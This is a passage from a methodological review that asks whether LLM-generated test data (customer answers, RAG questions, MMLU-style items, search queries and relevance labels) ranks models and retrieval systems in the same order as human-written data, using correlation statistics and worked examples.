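At the insight level, the agreement on F1 is much weaker than its r of 0.796 suggests. Rho is only 0.40, below the 0.45 that 20 models need to pass the usual significance test. The difference comes from Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3-small and one of the two Llama-2 models, which have the three lowest F1 scores on both datasets. Pearson's r is only 0.06 among the other 17 models, which score between 0.62 and 0.72 on the human answers. The synthetic benchmark could therefore identify the weakest models but gave almost no information about the order of the rest.

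The rankings agreed better on recall and precision, with a rho of about 0.75 each, than on F1, where rho was 0.40, even though F1 combines the two. This is probably because models differ in how many insights they tend to list. A model with a long list finds more of the true insights but also adds more wrong ones, so it gets high recall and low precision. On the human answers, recall and precision ranked the 20 models in roughly opposite orders, with a rho of -0.67 between them. If models that list more insights on the human answers also do so on the generated ones, the two datasets will rank models similarly on recall and on precision separately.

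F1 largely offsets the advantage of writing long lists, and most of the agreement disappears with it. The generated answers seem to have been better at identifying the models that write long lists than the models that write good ones. A company that mainly fears missing a complaint may still find a ranking by recall useful, but it could probably find the models with long lists by counting the entries, without any labels.

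GPT-4 also judged the matches on both datasets, so any bias towards one model's phrasing may have raised the agreement.

### Errors carried over from the first step

Francis and colleagues attribute the low document-level scores partly to the order of the two steps. If a model leaves "parts arrive late" off its list of insights in the first step, it can't assign that insight to any answer in the second, and it loses a point for every customer who made the complaint. One omission can cause hundreds of errors this way.

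A later project gives some support to this explanation. The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a tool for analysing public consultations, and three members of the MIMDE team worked on it. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a dataset that looks like MIMDE's human benchmark. It has five questions answered by 1,000 crowdworkers, with three annotators per answer and the same majority rule. When the tool was given a list of themes written by people and only had to do the mapping, its F1 on the five questions ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 and averaged 0.72. The best model in MIMDE reached 0.45 with a list of themes it had written itself.

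Some of that gain comes from using newer models and having several of them vote on each label, rather than from the better list. Still, the Department for Transport draws the same conclusion as Francis and colleagues about why the earlier scores were so low.

However, low scores are different from a changed order, and the explanation that errors carry over from finding insights to mapping them fits the results badly. The models found more of the insights in the generated answers than in the human ones, so fewer errors should have carried over, but their mapping was worse. Models that found more insights should also have mapped more of them correctly, but on the human answers they tended to map fewer correctly. Rho between recall at the two levels is about -0.4 for the 18 models whose names clearly match in both tables. Cohere Command R+ found the most insights but ranked fourteenth in mapping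 them, while Phi-3-small found the fewest but tied for second in mapping.

With 18 models, a rho of -0.4 could be due to chance. But if omissions in the first step were the main reason some models mapped better than others, rho should have been clearly positive. On the generated answers, it is close to zero.

### Labels that nobody checked

Wrong labels are another possible cause. When prompted to include two insights, the writing model might leave one out or hint at it too faintly for any reader to notice. It might also add an insight that the prompt didn't request. For example, the retired farmer could complain about the price of a pump because that seems in character. A model that correctly identifies the complaint would then lose precision because the labels don't include it.

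Writing models do omit requested content, as Bommarito found in SHELF after telling one to avoid topic words. The method of choosing the labels first and then generating the text is older than MIMDE. In 2023, *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* used it to produce 1.8 million examples for training models to extract facts. Human evaluators judged their quality to be higher than that of existing datasets. Francis and colleagues had no human evaluation of their generated answers, and they recommend that future work add one.

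Wrong labels would certainly lower the scores. To see what they do to the order of the models, suppose that half of the requested insights are missing from the text. Three models find 60%, 50% and 40% of the insights that are really there. If no model ever assigns an insight that is absent, each one gets exactly half the recall it deserves:

measured recall = (1 − share of missing insights) × true recall

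The scores become 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The gaps halve, but the order is the same, and Pearson's r and Spearman's rho between the true and measured scores are both still 1. The missing labels add no information, so the test behaves like one with half as many labels. That would matter much less for a test with thousands of answers than for one with 100.

Label errors that affect all models equally therefore can't explain why the agreement vanished. As with BenchMaker's faulty items, the ranking can change only if the errors affect models differently. This happens if some models guess more freely than others. An insight that the writing model left out usually still fits the question and the persona, so a model that assigns every plausible insight will often match the label by luck. The last column below assumes that A never assigns a missing insight, B does so 20% of the time, and C 40%.

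| Model | True recall | Measured recall, no guessing | Measured recall, with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The order is now reversed. Model C benefits from labels that a careful reader would reject. Its guesses would lower its precision elsewhere, but a ranking by recall wouldn't show that.

Social researchers who reviewed the transport department's tool found that it sometimes over-read answers in this way, assigning related themes without enough direct evidence. On the human-labelled datasets, its recall was 0.90 and its precision 0.71, so it assigned more themes than the annotators did. It is unknown whether the 20 models in MIMDE differed enough in this respect.

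Missing insights alone are also unlikely to explain the size of the drop. If mapping was otherwise equally hard on both datasets, about 56% of the requested insights would have to be missing or unrecognisable to reduce average recall from 0.31 to 0.14. That seems a lot for a prompt that asks for at most three insights. A smaller share of bad labels, combined with other problems, is more plausible.

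### More insights in each answer

The generated answers contained about 2.0 insights on average, and the human ones about 1.3. Francis and colleagues mention this difference as another reason for the low scores on the generated answers. It could also have changed the order of the models, even if every label was correct.

A model that assigns one insight to each answer, always correctly, can rank above a model that looks for every insight but finds each one only 70% of the time. If seven in ten human answers contain one insight and the rest contain two, which gives the average of 1.3, the first model has an average recall of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the second.

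Now suppose that a third of the generated answers contain one insight, a third two and a third three, for an average of 2.0. The first model's recall falls to (1 + 0.50 + 0.33)/3 = 0.61. The second model still gets 0.70 and moves ahead. The order changes even though both models read as well as before, because naming several insights raises recall much more often with the generated answers than with the human ones.

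This fault in the design of the test data is easy to avoid. A tester who knows roughly how many points real customers make can ask the writing model for the same mix. The pump company could count the complaints in 50 real answers before generating any new ones. However, this mismatch can't explain the most extreme scores. A model that names one correct insight per answer would still have a recall of 0.61 in the example, but Phi-3-small's recall on MIMDE's generated answers was 0.01.

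### Models that returned almost nothing

Some of the document-level scores seem to reflect missing output more than poor reading. On the generated answers, Phi-3-small had a recall of 0.01 and a precision of 0.92. It had extracted 68% of the insights from the same answers with a precision of 0.95, so it could apparently read them. The simplest interpretation is that it assigned hardly any insights in the mapping step, perhaps because it didn't return its results in the required form.

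The high precision may come from the scoring rule. If a model assigns no insights, precision is zero divided by zero, and the tester has to choose a value. The Department for Transport counts such cases as 1 in its own evaluation, but the choice made almost no difference because its tool rarely produced them. If Francis and colleagues used the same convention, a model that returned nothing would have had perfect precision.

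Mistral-large's scores on the human answers fit this suspicion. Its precision was 0.86, its recall 0.10 and its F1 0.07. For a single set of results, F1 always lies between precision and recall, so an F1 below both can only come from averaging several sets. Suppose the model returned nothing for four of the five questions, and had a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.50 on the fifth. Its F1 on that question would be 0.375. With a precision of 1 for each empty question, the averages are:

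precision = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.30)/5 = 0.86

recall = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.50)/5 = 0.10

F1 = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.375)/5 = 0.075

These are almost exactly the published numbers. Other patterns could produce them too, and only the raw outputs could settle what happened.

Failures like these differ between models and between datasets, so they can easily change how the models rank. Phi-3-small tied for second place in recall on the human answers and came last on the generated ones. Phi-3.5-mini came last on the human answers and fifth on the generated ones. These two models account for just over half of the sum of squared rank differences that makes rho so low.

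Six of the 20 models had recall of at most 0.10 but precision above 0.5 on one of the datasets. Without those six, rho rises from 0.22 to about 0.5 for document-level recall and from 0.18 to about 0.5 for F1. This suggests that the generated answers carried some information about the ranking of the models whose mapping step worked.

That result needs caution, because we chose the rule for leaving out models after looking at the published scores, and it removes some of the models whose rankings disagree most. Almost any rule that does this will raise the correlation. The result also depends on the exact cut-off. If we left out every model with a recall of 0.10 or less, whatever its precision, two more models would go and rho for recall would be about 0.7. With 14 models, the value of 0.5 is slightly too low to be significant.

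A buyer also can't ignore these failures, because a test should show whether a model returns nothing when it reads real customers' answers. The generated answers did not reveal this problem in Phi-3.5-mini, and they would have led a buyer to reject Phi-3-small, which worked well on the human answers. Francis and colleagues point out that using identical prompts probably understates what many of the models can do. A company that plans to adapt its prompt to the chosen model should fix such failures before ranking the models.

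### Scores close to zero

A floor effect is a possible explanation, since recall on the generated answers ran only from 0.01 to 0.29. The models' scores had a standard deviation of less than 8 points on those answers, compared with 12 on the human answers, and smaller gaps between scores are easier to reverse.

A floor effect makes a ranking unreliable by letting chance decide the order, but a dataset this large leaves less room for chance in the choice of answers. The human benchmark had about 1,000 answers to each of its five questions, and Francis and colleagues describe the generated dataset as comparable. With 5,000 independent answers, the standard error of a recall near 0.14 would be about 0.005. The difference between Phi-3-small's 0.01 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.29 is far too large to come from that kind of noise.

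The answers are not fully independent, though, because all answers to a question depend on the same extracted list. The two datasets contained 121 distinct insights, or about 12 per question in each dataset if the datasets shared none. When a model misses a common insight, its score drops on hundreds of answers. The document-level results therefore depend on a few dozen decisions in the first step as well as on thousands of answers, and a second run of the same model could have given a noticeably different score. Chance may have affected the results more than the number of answers suggests, particularly for models in the middle of the ranking.

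The human labels also add some uncertainty. On the dataset that resembles MIMDE's, the annotators' agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.34 to 0.51 depending on the question, where 1 is perfect. Taking the majority of three annotators removes part of this noise. If the rest affects all models alike, it should average out over thousands of answers and leave the models' order intact.

### Why a collection hides missing labels

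A model needs to notice an insight in only a few answers to put it on the list. The models could therefore extract 68% to 93% of the intended insights from the collection even if many generated answers lacked the ones they were supposed to contain.

Suppose a model notices an insight in any single answer with probability q, and k answers express it. If these chances are independent, the probability that the model notices it at least once is

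P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose q = 0.2 and the labels place an insight in 40 answers. If all 40 express it, the model is practically certain to find it. If the writing model left it out of half of them, the probability P of finding it is still 0.99, but document-level recall for the insight falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

This protection is much weaker for rare insights. With labels on four answers, P is 0.59 if all four express the insight and 0.36 if only two do. The formula also simplifies the task by ignoring that a model has to keep the insight when it merges its lists. But it explains how a synthetic benchmark can look sound for a whole collection while a large share of its individual labels are wrong. High extraction scores are therefore no evidence that the labels of single documents are correct.

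Two government evaluations found the same effect of pooling in human data. They ranked themes rather than models, but the arithmetic is similar. In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), the Incubator for AI, a UK government team that builds AI products, tested its tool Consult on answers to a public consultation about disability benefits. The tool assigned themes to 70,738 answers, and human reviewers then changed the themes of 27% of the answers. When the team ranked the themes by frequency, these corrections moved each theme by only half a place on average, and just 4 of 140 themes moved more than two places.

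Reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed only 6,498, so Consult had missed far more labels than it had wrongly applied, and the errors didn't cancel out. The ranking of themes held because the omissions affected most themes to a similar degree, so common themes stayed ahead of rarer ones, as in the example of the three models whose recall fell by half. The comparison left out themes that occurred in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question, where a few errors could have changed the order more easily. The reviewers also saw Consult's labels before making their own decisions, so they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

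Pooling many documents preserves a ranking only where the real differences are large. The transport department's tool had an average F1 of 0.75 for single answers, and its ranking of themes by frequency had an average rho of 0.86 with the human ranking. On one question from a transport survey, however, rho was only 0.51, although the F1 of 0.71 was close to the average. About two thirds of the themes in that question occurred almost equally often, so small errors were enough to reorder them.

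An error rate of this size may not matter to the pump company's managers if they only want to know whether late parts or leaking seals cause more complaints. It matters a great deal to a customer who reported a dangerous fault and doesn't get a call. A test for deciding which customers to call has to score single answers, and good results on the whole collection don't make it credible.

### What could separate the explanations

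None of the proposed causes has been tested directly, but two fairly simple experiments would narrow them down. The first would give every model the same correct list of insights and score only the mapping. If the human and generated answers then ranked the models alike, differences between the models' own lists would explain the earlier disagreement. The second would have three people annotate the generated answers, exactly as they did the human ones, and score the models again with the new labels. If agreement rose, that would mean the requested insights had been a poor answer key.

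The transport department's evaluation took the first of these steps, but only for one tool and only on human data. Francis and colleagues offered their code and datasets on request and said they would publish them later. Anyone with the raw outputs could also easily count how many answers each model left without any label. The published scores suggest that failed outputs and the larger number of insights per answer caused some of the loss of agreement on single documents, but they can't show how much the unchecked labels contributed.

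## Does agreement depend on which component or which average is compared?

In MIMDE, human and generated answers agreed more closely about the models at one step of the task than at the next. The pump company's assistant also works in steps, since it must find the right page of a manual before it can answer a customer. Companies often build such assistants with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *RAG-NIMBF* (2026) describes as the standard architecture for answering questions from a collection of documents. Software splits the manuals into passages and stores them in a searchable form. When a customer asks a question, a retriever picks the passages that seem most relevant, and in some systems a reranker then improves their order. The answering model reads the question and these passages and writes the reply. The reply can be wrong because the model didn't receive the right passage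 or because it misread it.

The company therefore has to choose both retrieval settings and an answering model. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested whether generated questions help with each choice. They concluded that the questions are reliable for comparing retrieval settings but not for comparing answering models.

### Two experiments with the same questions

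The study used four collections of documents. Two are public and based on Wikipedia: SQuAD, where crowdworkers wrote questions with very short answers, and ASQA, whose questions are deliberately ambiguous and have long answers. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, contain product and sales documents from the software company Pegasystems, with questions people had asked its internal assistants. Each collection had 94 to 100 human questions and another 100 that GPT-4o wrote along with reference answers.

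The first experiment compared four systems that all used GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. Three retrieved up to one, five or ten passages, and the fourth retrieved ten even if some matched the question poorly. The second experiment kept the retrieval settings fixed and compared five answering models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model was missing from the Sales results because Pegasystems had withdrawn it from its platform.

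The table gives Kendall's tau between the human and generated rankings, averaged over the four collections.

| Measure | What earns a good score | Tau, retrieval varies | Tau, answering model varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Words and phrases that also occur in the reference answer | 0.84 | -0.35 |
| ROUGE | Words in the same order as in the reference | 0.67 | -0.30 |
| Levenshtein similarity | Few character changes needed to match the reference | 0.50 | -0.30 |
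| Semantic similarity | A meaning close to the reference | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Refusals | Few refusals to answer | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Faithfulness | Claims that the retrieved passages support | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Context precision | Useful passages near the top of the list | 0.08 | -0.12 |
| Answer relevance | A reply that addresses the question | 0.67 | 0.05 |

Averaged over all measures and collections, tau was 0.60 when retrieval varied and very close to zero when the answering model varied. The eight measures are not independent, because a system that often refuses to answer will do badly on all of them. Every question has an answer in the documents, so a refusal counts as an error and sets the other seven scores to zero.

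Context precision is the exception in the first experiment. For most of the human questions, the system that retrieved one passage did clearly worse than the others, but for the generated ones, all four systems scored high, and their scores were too close together to rank them. On Sales, tau was -0.67, so the human and generated questions ordered five of the six pairs of systems differently. Van Elburg and colleagues infer that the best-matching passage was usually enough to answer a generated question. This is plausible, because a model that writes a question from a document tends to reuse the document's terms, which makes the document easy to find.

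In the second experiment, context precision is of little use for comparing the answering models. All the systems used the same retriever, so differences in their scores should come mainly from refusals and from inconsistency in the judge model.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were too specific. On ASQA, for example, one human question asks how many state parks there are in Virginia, while a generated one asks which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. The generated question leaves less room for different valid answers, so it may not show how well a model handles a vague request. The mismatch is reversed on SQuAD, where a human question asks for the original meaning of "Norman", with the expected answer "Viking", while a generated one asks more broadly where the Normans came from and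 how they settled in Normandy.

If this mismatch were the main problem, SQuAD should have done badly in both experiments. It had the lowest average tau when retrieval varied (0.44) but the highest when the answering model varied (0.29). In the latter experiment, ASQA followed at 0.05, Launchpad at -0.07 and Sales at -0.33.

Differences in answer style are another explanation. Human reference answers averaged 4 words on SQuAD and 204 on Sales, while generated answers varied much less in length between collections. This difference alone can reverse the ranking of two models when the measure counts shared words. Suppose models A and B both answer correctly, A in 150 words and B in 30. The invented numbers below use F1 on shared words.

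| Reference answer | Words shared by A | Words shared by B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 200 words | 90 | 24 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Generated, 20 words | 16 | 14 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

The model whose answers are closer in length to the reference ranks higher, so changing the reference length can reverse the ranking. This may be what happened on Sales, where the rankings reversed completely on BLEU, ROUGE and Levenshtein similarity (tau of -1.00) but were identical on refusals (tau of 1.00), which don't depend on style. However, the answer lengths also differed greatly on SQuAD, where the rankings on the same three measures didn't reverse (taus of 0.00, 0.60 and 0.60). Style also can't be the only cause, because the rankings disagreed on answer relevance, which doesn't use a reference answer.

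Experts produced the human references for Launchpad and Sales by editing answers that Pegasystems' assistants had given to real users. The edited answers may still resemble the style of the models behind those assistants, so the human benchmark, too, could favor candidates that write the same way. Some of the disagreement on these two collections could therefore come from the human references.

The third explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the questions and was also one of the models on the panel. Whether models do better on tests they wrote is a separate question, but a little arithmetic limits how much it can explain here. Moving one model within a ranking of five changes its order relative to at most four others. Even if all four pairs reversed, the other six would stay the same, and tau would be

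tau = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.20

With four models, as on Sales, the lowest possible value is 0. In the second experiment, 17 of the 32 taus are below these limits, so an advantage for GPT-4o alone can't explain them. An advantage shared by all three OpenAI models could explain more.

Finally, van Elburg and colleagues point out that the systems in the first experiment all had the same answering model and therefore wrote in a similar style. If generated questions favour GPT-4o-mini's style, all four systems gain about the same amount, so the advantage is part of the shared shift b in the earlier formula and cancels. In the second experiment, each answering model has its own style, so the advantage is part of the remainder d(i) and can change the ranking. This explains the contrast between the experiments better than the other three suggestions do.

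Coverage may also have contributed, particularly on Sales. GPT-4o wrote its 100 Sales questions from just 20 of the collection's 29,987 documents, five per document, and those 20 could easily miss most of what salespeople ask about.

### An order anyone could have guessed

The retrieval experiment may have succeeded partly because the ranking was easy to predict. The four systems differ mainly in how much text the answering model receives, and more text gave better scores on most measures and collections. Someone could have guessed the ranking without any test questions by ordering the systems from one passage to ten. A tau of 0.67 means that only one of the six pairs of systems is reversed, and that pair could be the two systems that both retrieve up to ten passages.

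Pega's *AI Lab* (2026), a post about the study for the company's customers, fits this interpretation. It reports that retrieving ten passages generally worked well with both kinds of questions. This finding is useful, but it concerns only one setting, repeated on four collections.

It is harder for generated questions to substitute for human-written ones when a change to the retriever helps with only some questions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports such a case from a university faculty's information system, comparing 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students supplied in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and drew on 165 sources, while the students' averaged 6.8 words and drew on 53. Many of the students' questions were about a few administrative topics, and some were about matters that the generated set didn't cover.

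Tuning the system on the generated questions led to a hybrid retriever, which combines search by meaning with search by keywords. The keyword search helped with the long generated questions, which contain many words to match, but not with the students' short ones, and it made the system up to eight times slower than the fastest configuration. So tuning on generated questions can also lead to the wrong retrieval settings, even with many more questions than van Elburg and colleagues had.

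The pump company could run into the same problem. "What is the recommended interval for replacing the shaft seal?" contains several words from the manual, but "pump dripping again" may contain none. A common filter, which keeps only generated questions for which a search finds the source passage, could make this worse. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the filter might make a benchmark more reliable, and it does remove questions that fit no passage well. But it also removes valid questions whose answers are hard to find, and those are the most likely to reveal a weak retriever.

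### What four or five systems can show

Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings have a tau of at least 0.67 with any given ranking, so a random ranking would reach that value one time in six. Van Elburg and colleagues did not test for significance because they had so few systems.

The averages are more informative. If human and generated rankings were unrelated and the four collections were independent, the average tau in the first experiment would fall between about -0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases. The averages for BLEU, ROUGE, semantic similarity, faithfulness, refusals and answer relevance lie above this range. So the agreement on retrieval is probably not due to chance, even if it mostly reflects the benefit of more text.

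For the second experiment, the range is about -0.4 to 0.4. Only refusals, at 0.45, fall outside it, and one result slightly outside the range is not surprising among eight measures. The experiment provides no good evidence that generated questions can rank answering models, but it can't rule out moderate agreement on some measures, such as semantic similarity. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The writing model also received a fairly simple prompt without examples of real questions, so a more careful method might do better.

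A larger study could combine the two experiments. The four retrieval settings and five answering models make 20 systems, and tools such as *RAG-NIMBF* can run every combination automatically. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, of which 30 differ only in retrieval settings, 40 differ only in the answering model, and 120 differ in both. A single tau over all 190 pairs could be high because the retrieval settings have large effects, even if the 40 pairs that matter for choosing an answering model are in the wrong order. Reporting tau separately for the 30 pairs and the 40 pairs would avoid this.

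### One set of scores, three correlations

Averaging can change the apparent agreement as much as the choice of component does. To test *YourBench*, Shashidhar and colleagues generated new questions from documents to imitate seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Eight Llama and Qwen models answered both the original and the generated questions. When each model's scores were averaged over the seven subjects, the two rankings were identical (rho = 1.00). When each model's score in each subject was treated as a separate data point, 56 in all, rho was only 0.298.

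Shashidhar and colleagues suggest that the lower figure may reflect variation between subjects or noise in single measurements. Variation in difficulty can lower the figure even if every model is ranked correctly. Suppose, for example, that the pump company tests three models on two subjects.

| Model | Torque, human | Torque, generated | Leaks, human | Leaks, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
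| B | 85 | 45 | 55 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 50 | 70 |

The order is A, B, C in every column, so rho is 1 within each subject. The models' averages also give a rho of 1. But pooling all six pairs of scores gives a rho of -0.54, because the generated questions are harder on torque and easier on leaks. Pooling compares A's score on torque with C's score on leaks, which doesn't help in choosing a model.

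The published scores for each subject show the same thing in the MMLU comparison. The table shows the eight models' average accuracy and the rho between the human and generated rankings within each subject, calculated from those scores. The last column excludes Llama-2-7B and the oldest 7B Qwen model, which came last and second to last on both versions of every subject.

| Subject | Human average | Generated average | Rho, eight models | Rho, without the two weakest |
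|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 75% | 67% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Social science | 83% | 48% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Virology | 51% | 58% | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| World religions | 81% | 53% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| International law | 79% | 77% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Nutrition | 75% | 78% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Anatomy | 66% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Social science was the easiest subject on the human version and the hardest on the generated one. Such shifts in difficulty explain nearly all of the gap between the pooled correlation and the others. Pearson's r for the 56 points is 0.38, but subtracting each subject's average from its scores raises it to 0.89. The same data give a rho of 1.00 for the models' average scores, 0.91 on average within subjects and 0.30 for the pooled scores. For someone choosing a model for one subject, the within-subject figure is the relevant one.

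### What averaging gains and hides

Averaging across subjects reduces noise. The generated astronomy scores are consistent with a test of 71 questions, which gives a standard error of 5 to 6 points, and four of the models formed two tied pairs just one question apart. For the average of all seven generated subjects, the standard error is about 1 point. Averaging also reduces the effect of quirks that favour a model in one subject but not in others, because the remainders d(i) partly cancel across subjects.

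Even so, the perfect ranking was partly luck. On the generated questions, the models in second, third and fourth place had averages of 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3%, and those in fifth and sixth place were only 0.4 points apart. If chance alone had decided the order within these two groups, it would have been right one time in 12. (Several of the averages printed alongside the subject scores don't match them and would give a rho of 0.93, but averages recalculated from the subject scores do give 1.00.)

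A reversal in one subject can disappear in the average. On the generated anatomy questions, Qwen2.5-7B beat the much larger Llama-3-70B by about 1 point, but on the human-written ones it was 8 points behind. Llama-3-70B still led the overall generated average by half a point. A medical school choosing between these two models based on the generated anatomy test would have picked the wrong one, even though rho for the averages was perfect.

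A school that only wanted the best of the eight models would still have chosen well using the generated questions. Qwen2.5-72B came first in all seven subjects on those questions. On the human-written questions, it was first or tied for first in six subjects and 1 point behind the leader in social science.

However, the high values of rho within subjects don't show that the generated questions measured knowledge of each subject, because the generated ranking for one subject agrees almost as well with the human ranking for another. Rho averages 0.90 over all 42 combinations of different subjects, compared with 0.91 for matching subjects. Generated law questions even predicted the human anatomy ranking slightly better than generated anatomy questions did, with a rho of 0.98 compared with 0.93.

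With models this unequal in general ability, generating questions about the right subject added hardly anything. The subject should matter more when the candidates are close in general ability but have different strengths, as when someone needs a specialist. The pump company could check this by comparing how well its generated pump questions and a general benchmark each match the ranking from the inbox. If they match it equally well, the company didn't need the generated questions to choose its model.

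The conference version of *YourBench* repeats the exercise with MMLU-Pro and 86 models, and reports Pearson correlations from 0.91 to 0.99. Chance is a much smaller concern with 86 models than with eight. But the models range from 400 million to 405 billion parameters, so these correlations are weak evidence that generated questions can separate models of similar ability.

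## What has search evaluation learned from generated queries and relevance labels?

Search engine researchers have compared rankings from different test data for much longer than language model researchers have, and with larger panels than the RAG experiments had. Their test collections consist of documents, queries, and relevance labels, which record how well a document answers a query. Nobody can label millions of documents for every query, so organisers usually label only those that at least one competing system ranked near the top, and treat the rest as irrelevant. In the Deep Learning track of TREC, an evaluation campaign run by the US standards agency NIST, passage labels range from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

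The usual score is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It adds up the labels of the documents that a system returns, with less weight for those further down the list, and divides the sum by the best one possible:

DCG = Σ label(i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Suppose someone searches the pump manuals for "seal leaking", and a system returns passages labelled 3, 0 and 2, in that order. Its DCG is 3/1 + 0 + 2/2 = 4. If no other passage is relevant, the best order is 3, 2, 0, with a DCG of 4.26, so nDCG is 4/4.26 = 0.94. The common version, nDCG@10, counts only the first ten results. A system's score is its average nDCG@10 over all queries, and this score determines its rank.

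### Why the field compares labellers

People often disagree about whether a document is relevant to a query. The query "dog day afternoon meaning", for example, may be about a phrase or a film. If such disagreements changed the ranking of systems, a test collection would mostly measure one assessor's opinions, so researchers have relabelled collections and compared the rankings. The best-known study, by Voorhees, used two TREC collections of news articles and found a tau of 0.89 between rankings based on different labellers' judgments.

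Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise on the 43 queries of the 2019 Deep Learning track. Eight retrieval researchers relabelled the passages, with two researchers assigned to each query. Their agreement with the original labels, corrected for chance, was only 0.11 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect. The new labels still ranked the systems in almost the same order, with an average tau of 0.88. The order changes little because a strict assessor is strict with every system, and odd decisions on single queries partly average out.

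Agreement between people can be lower. In the *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), a second assessor's labels gave a tau of 0.83 for Chinese but 0.65 for another language, though the track relabelled only 28 query-language pairs in total. Generated labels with a tau of 0.85 may therefore be as good as a second person's.

### Changing one part at a time

Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues tested generated queries and generated labels separately in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (May 2024). They sampled 1,000 web passages and used GPT-4 to remove those that made no sense out of context. GPT-4 and a smaller model, T5, then wrote queries that the remaining passages would answer. Professional assessors reviewed 97 of these queries and kept 31, rejecting those that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages.

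The table compares the resulting rankings of 31 systems with the ranking from 51 real queries and human labels. The number of reversed pairs is approximate and is calculated from tau.

| Queries | Labels | Tau | Reversed pairs out of 465 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Human | 0.82 | 43 |
| Generated | Sparse | 0.16 | 196 |
| Generated | Generated by GPT-4 | 0.86 | 33 |

Sparse labels count only the passage from which the model wrote the query as relevant. They require no extra labeling, but here they made the ranking of systems almost useless. The assessors had found about 40 passages per generated query that contained at least part of an answer. A system whose top ten results all come from these 40 still scores zero under sparse labels if the source passage isn't among them. For example, if the model wrote a query from a pump manual's instructions for replacing a seal, a system gets no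 credit for finding a quick-start guide that also explains how to do it.

Sparse labels don't always fail. In *Overview of the TREC 2023 Deep Learning Track*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) recall that sparse human labels had given results quite close to those from much fuller labelling. Crowdworkers had made those labels by choosing a passage from the top results of the search engine Bing. They suspect that this selection matters, because a passage chosen over nine good alternatives is more likely to be one that a strong system ranks first. Rahmani and colleagues started from random passages instead.

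A single relevance label per query is also enough when only one document can be correct. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, studied searches by people who remember a film or a person but not the name. GPT-4o wrote such queries from summaries of Wikipedia pages, and the only correct result for each query was the page summarized. With the best settings, the rankings of 27 systems on generated and real queries had an average tau of about 0.75 in Chinese and 0.74 in Korean.

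In Japanese, the same method reached a tau of only 0.44 to 0.55. One of the Japanese settings had a tau of 0.45 but a Pearson's r of 0.95, so reporting r alone would have hidden the weak agreement between the rankings. Writing the instructions in English instead of Japanese raised tau to 0.55. However, the real queries are an imperfect reference, because He and colleagues filled gaps in some languages with queries machine-translated from English.

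In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4's labels produced a slightly higher tau than the assessors' labels, 0.86 compared with 0.82. The difference is about ten pairs, based on 31 queries, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 labels better than people. On the generated queries, GPT-4 gave the top grade to only 28% of the passages that the assessors had graded perfectly relevant. As with the complaints in MIMDE, agreement was poor on single documents but good after pooling.

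Building the collection also took human work. Assessors rejected about two thirds of the generated queries, but they rejected about two thirds of the real ones too, so the generated queries were not clearly worse candidates.

### High agreement overall, lower agreement at the top

*SynDL* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied generated labels on a much larger scale. It combined 1,988 queries from five years of the Deep Learning track and used GPT-4 to label 637,063 pairs of queries and passages. The resulting ranking of 37 systems from 2019 had a tau of 0.86 with the human ranking for nDCG@10 and 0.83 for nDCG@100. About three quarters of the queries came from people, so *SynDL* mainly tests generated labels.

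SynDL also ranked the five best systems of 2023 in the same order as human labels did. It raised all five scores by similar amounts (21 to 23 points), which preserved the order. This agreement is less impressive because three of the five systems came from one research group and the other two had identical scores under human labels.

The main objection to these studies is that their panels include systems of very different quality, which makes a high tau easier to reach. In Craswell and colleagues' table of 35 systems for 2023, nDCG@10 runs from 0.24 to 0.70, and about 79% of the pairs are more than 5 points apart. A test that ordered all of those pairs correctly and guessed the rest would reach a tau of about 0.79. The official report gives a tau of 0.85 between real and generated queries, while Rahmani and colleagues found 0.82 for 31 systems. One likely reason for the difference is that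 the official report included four more systems, all among the seven weakest.

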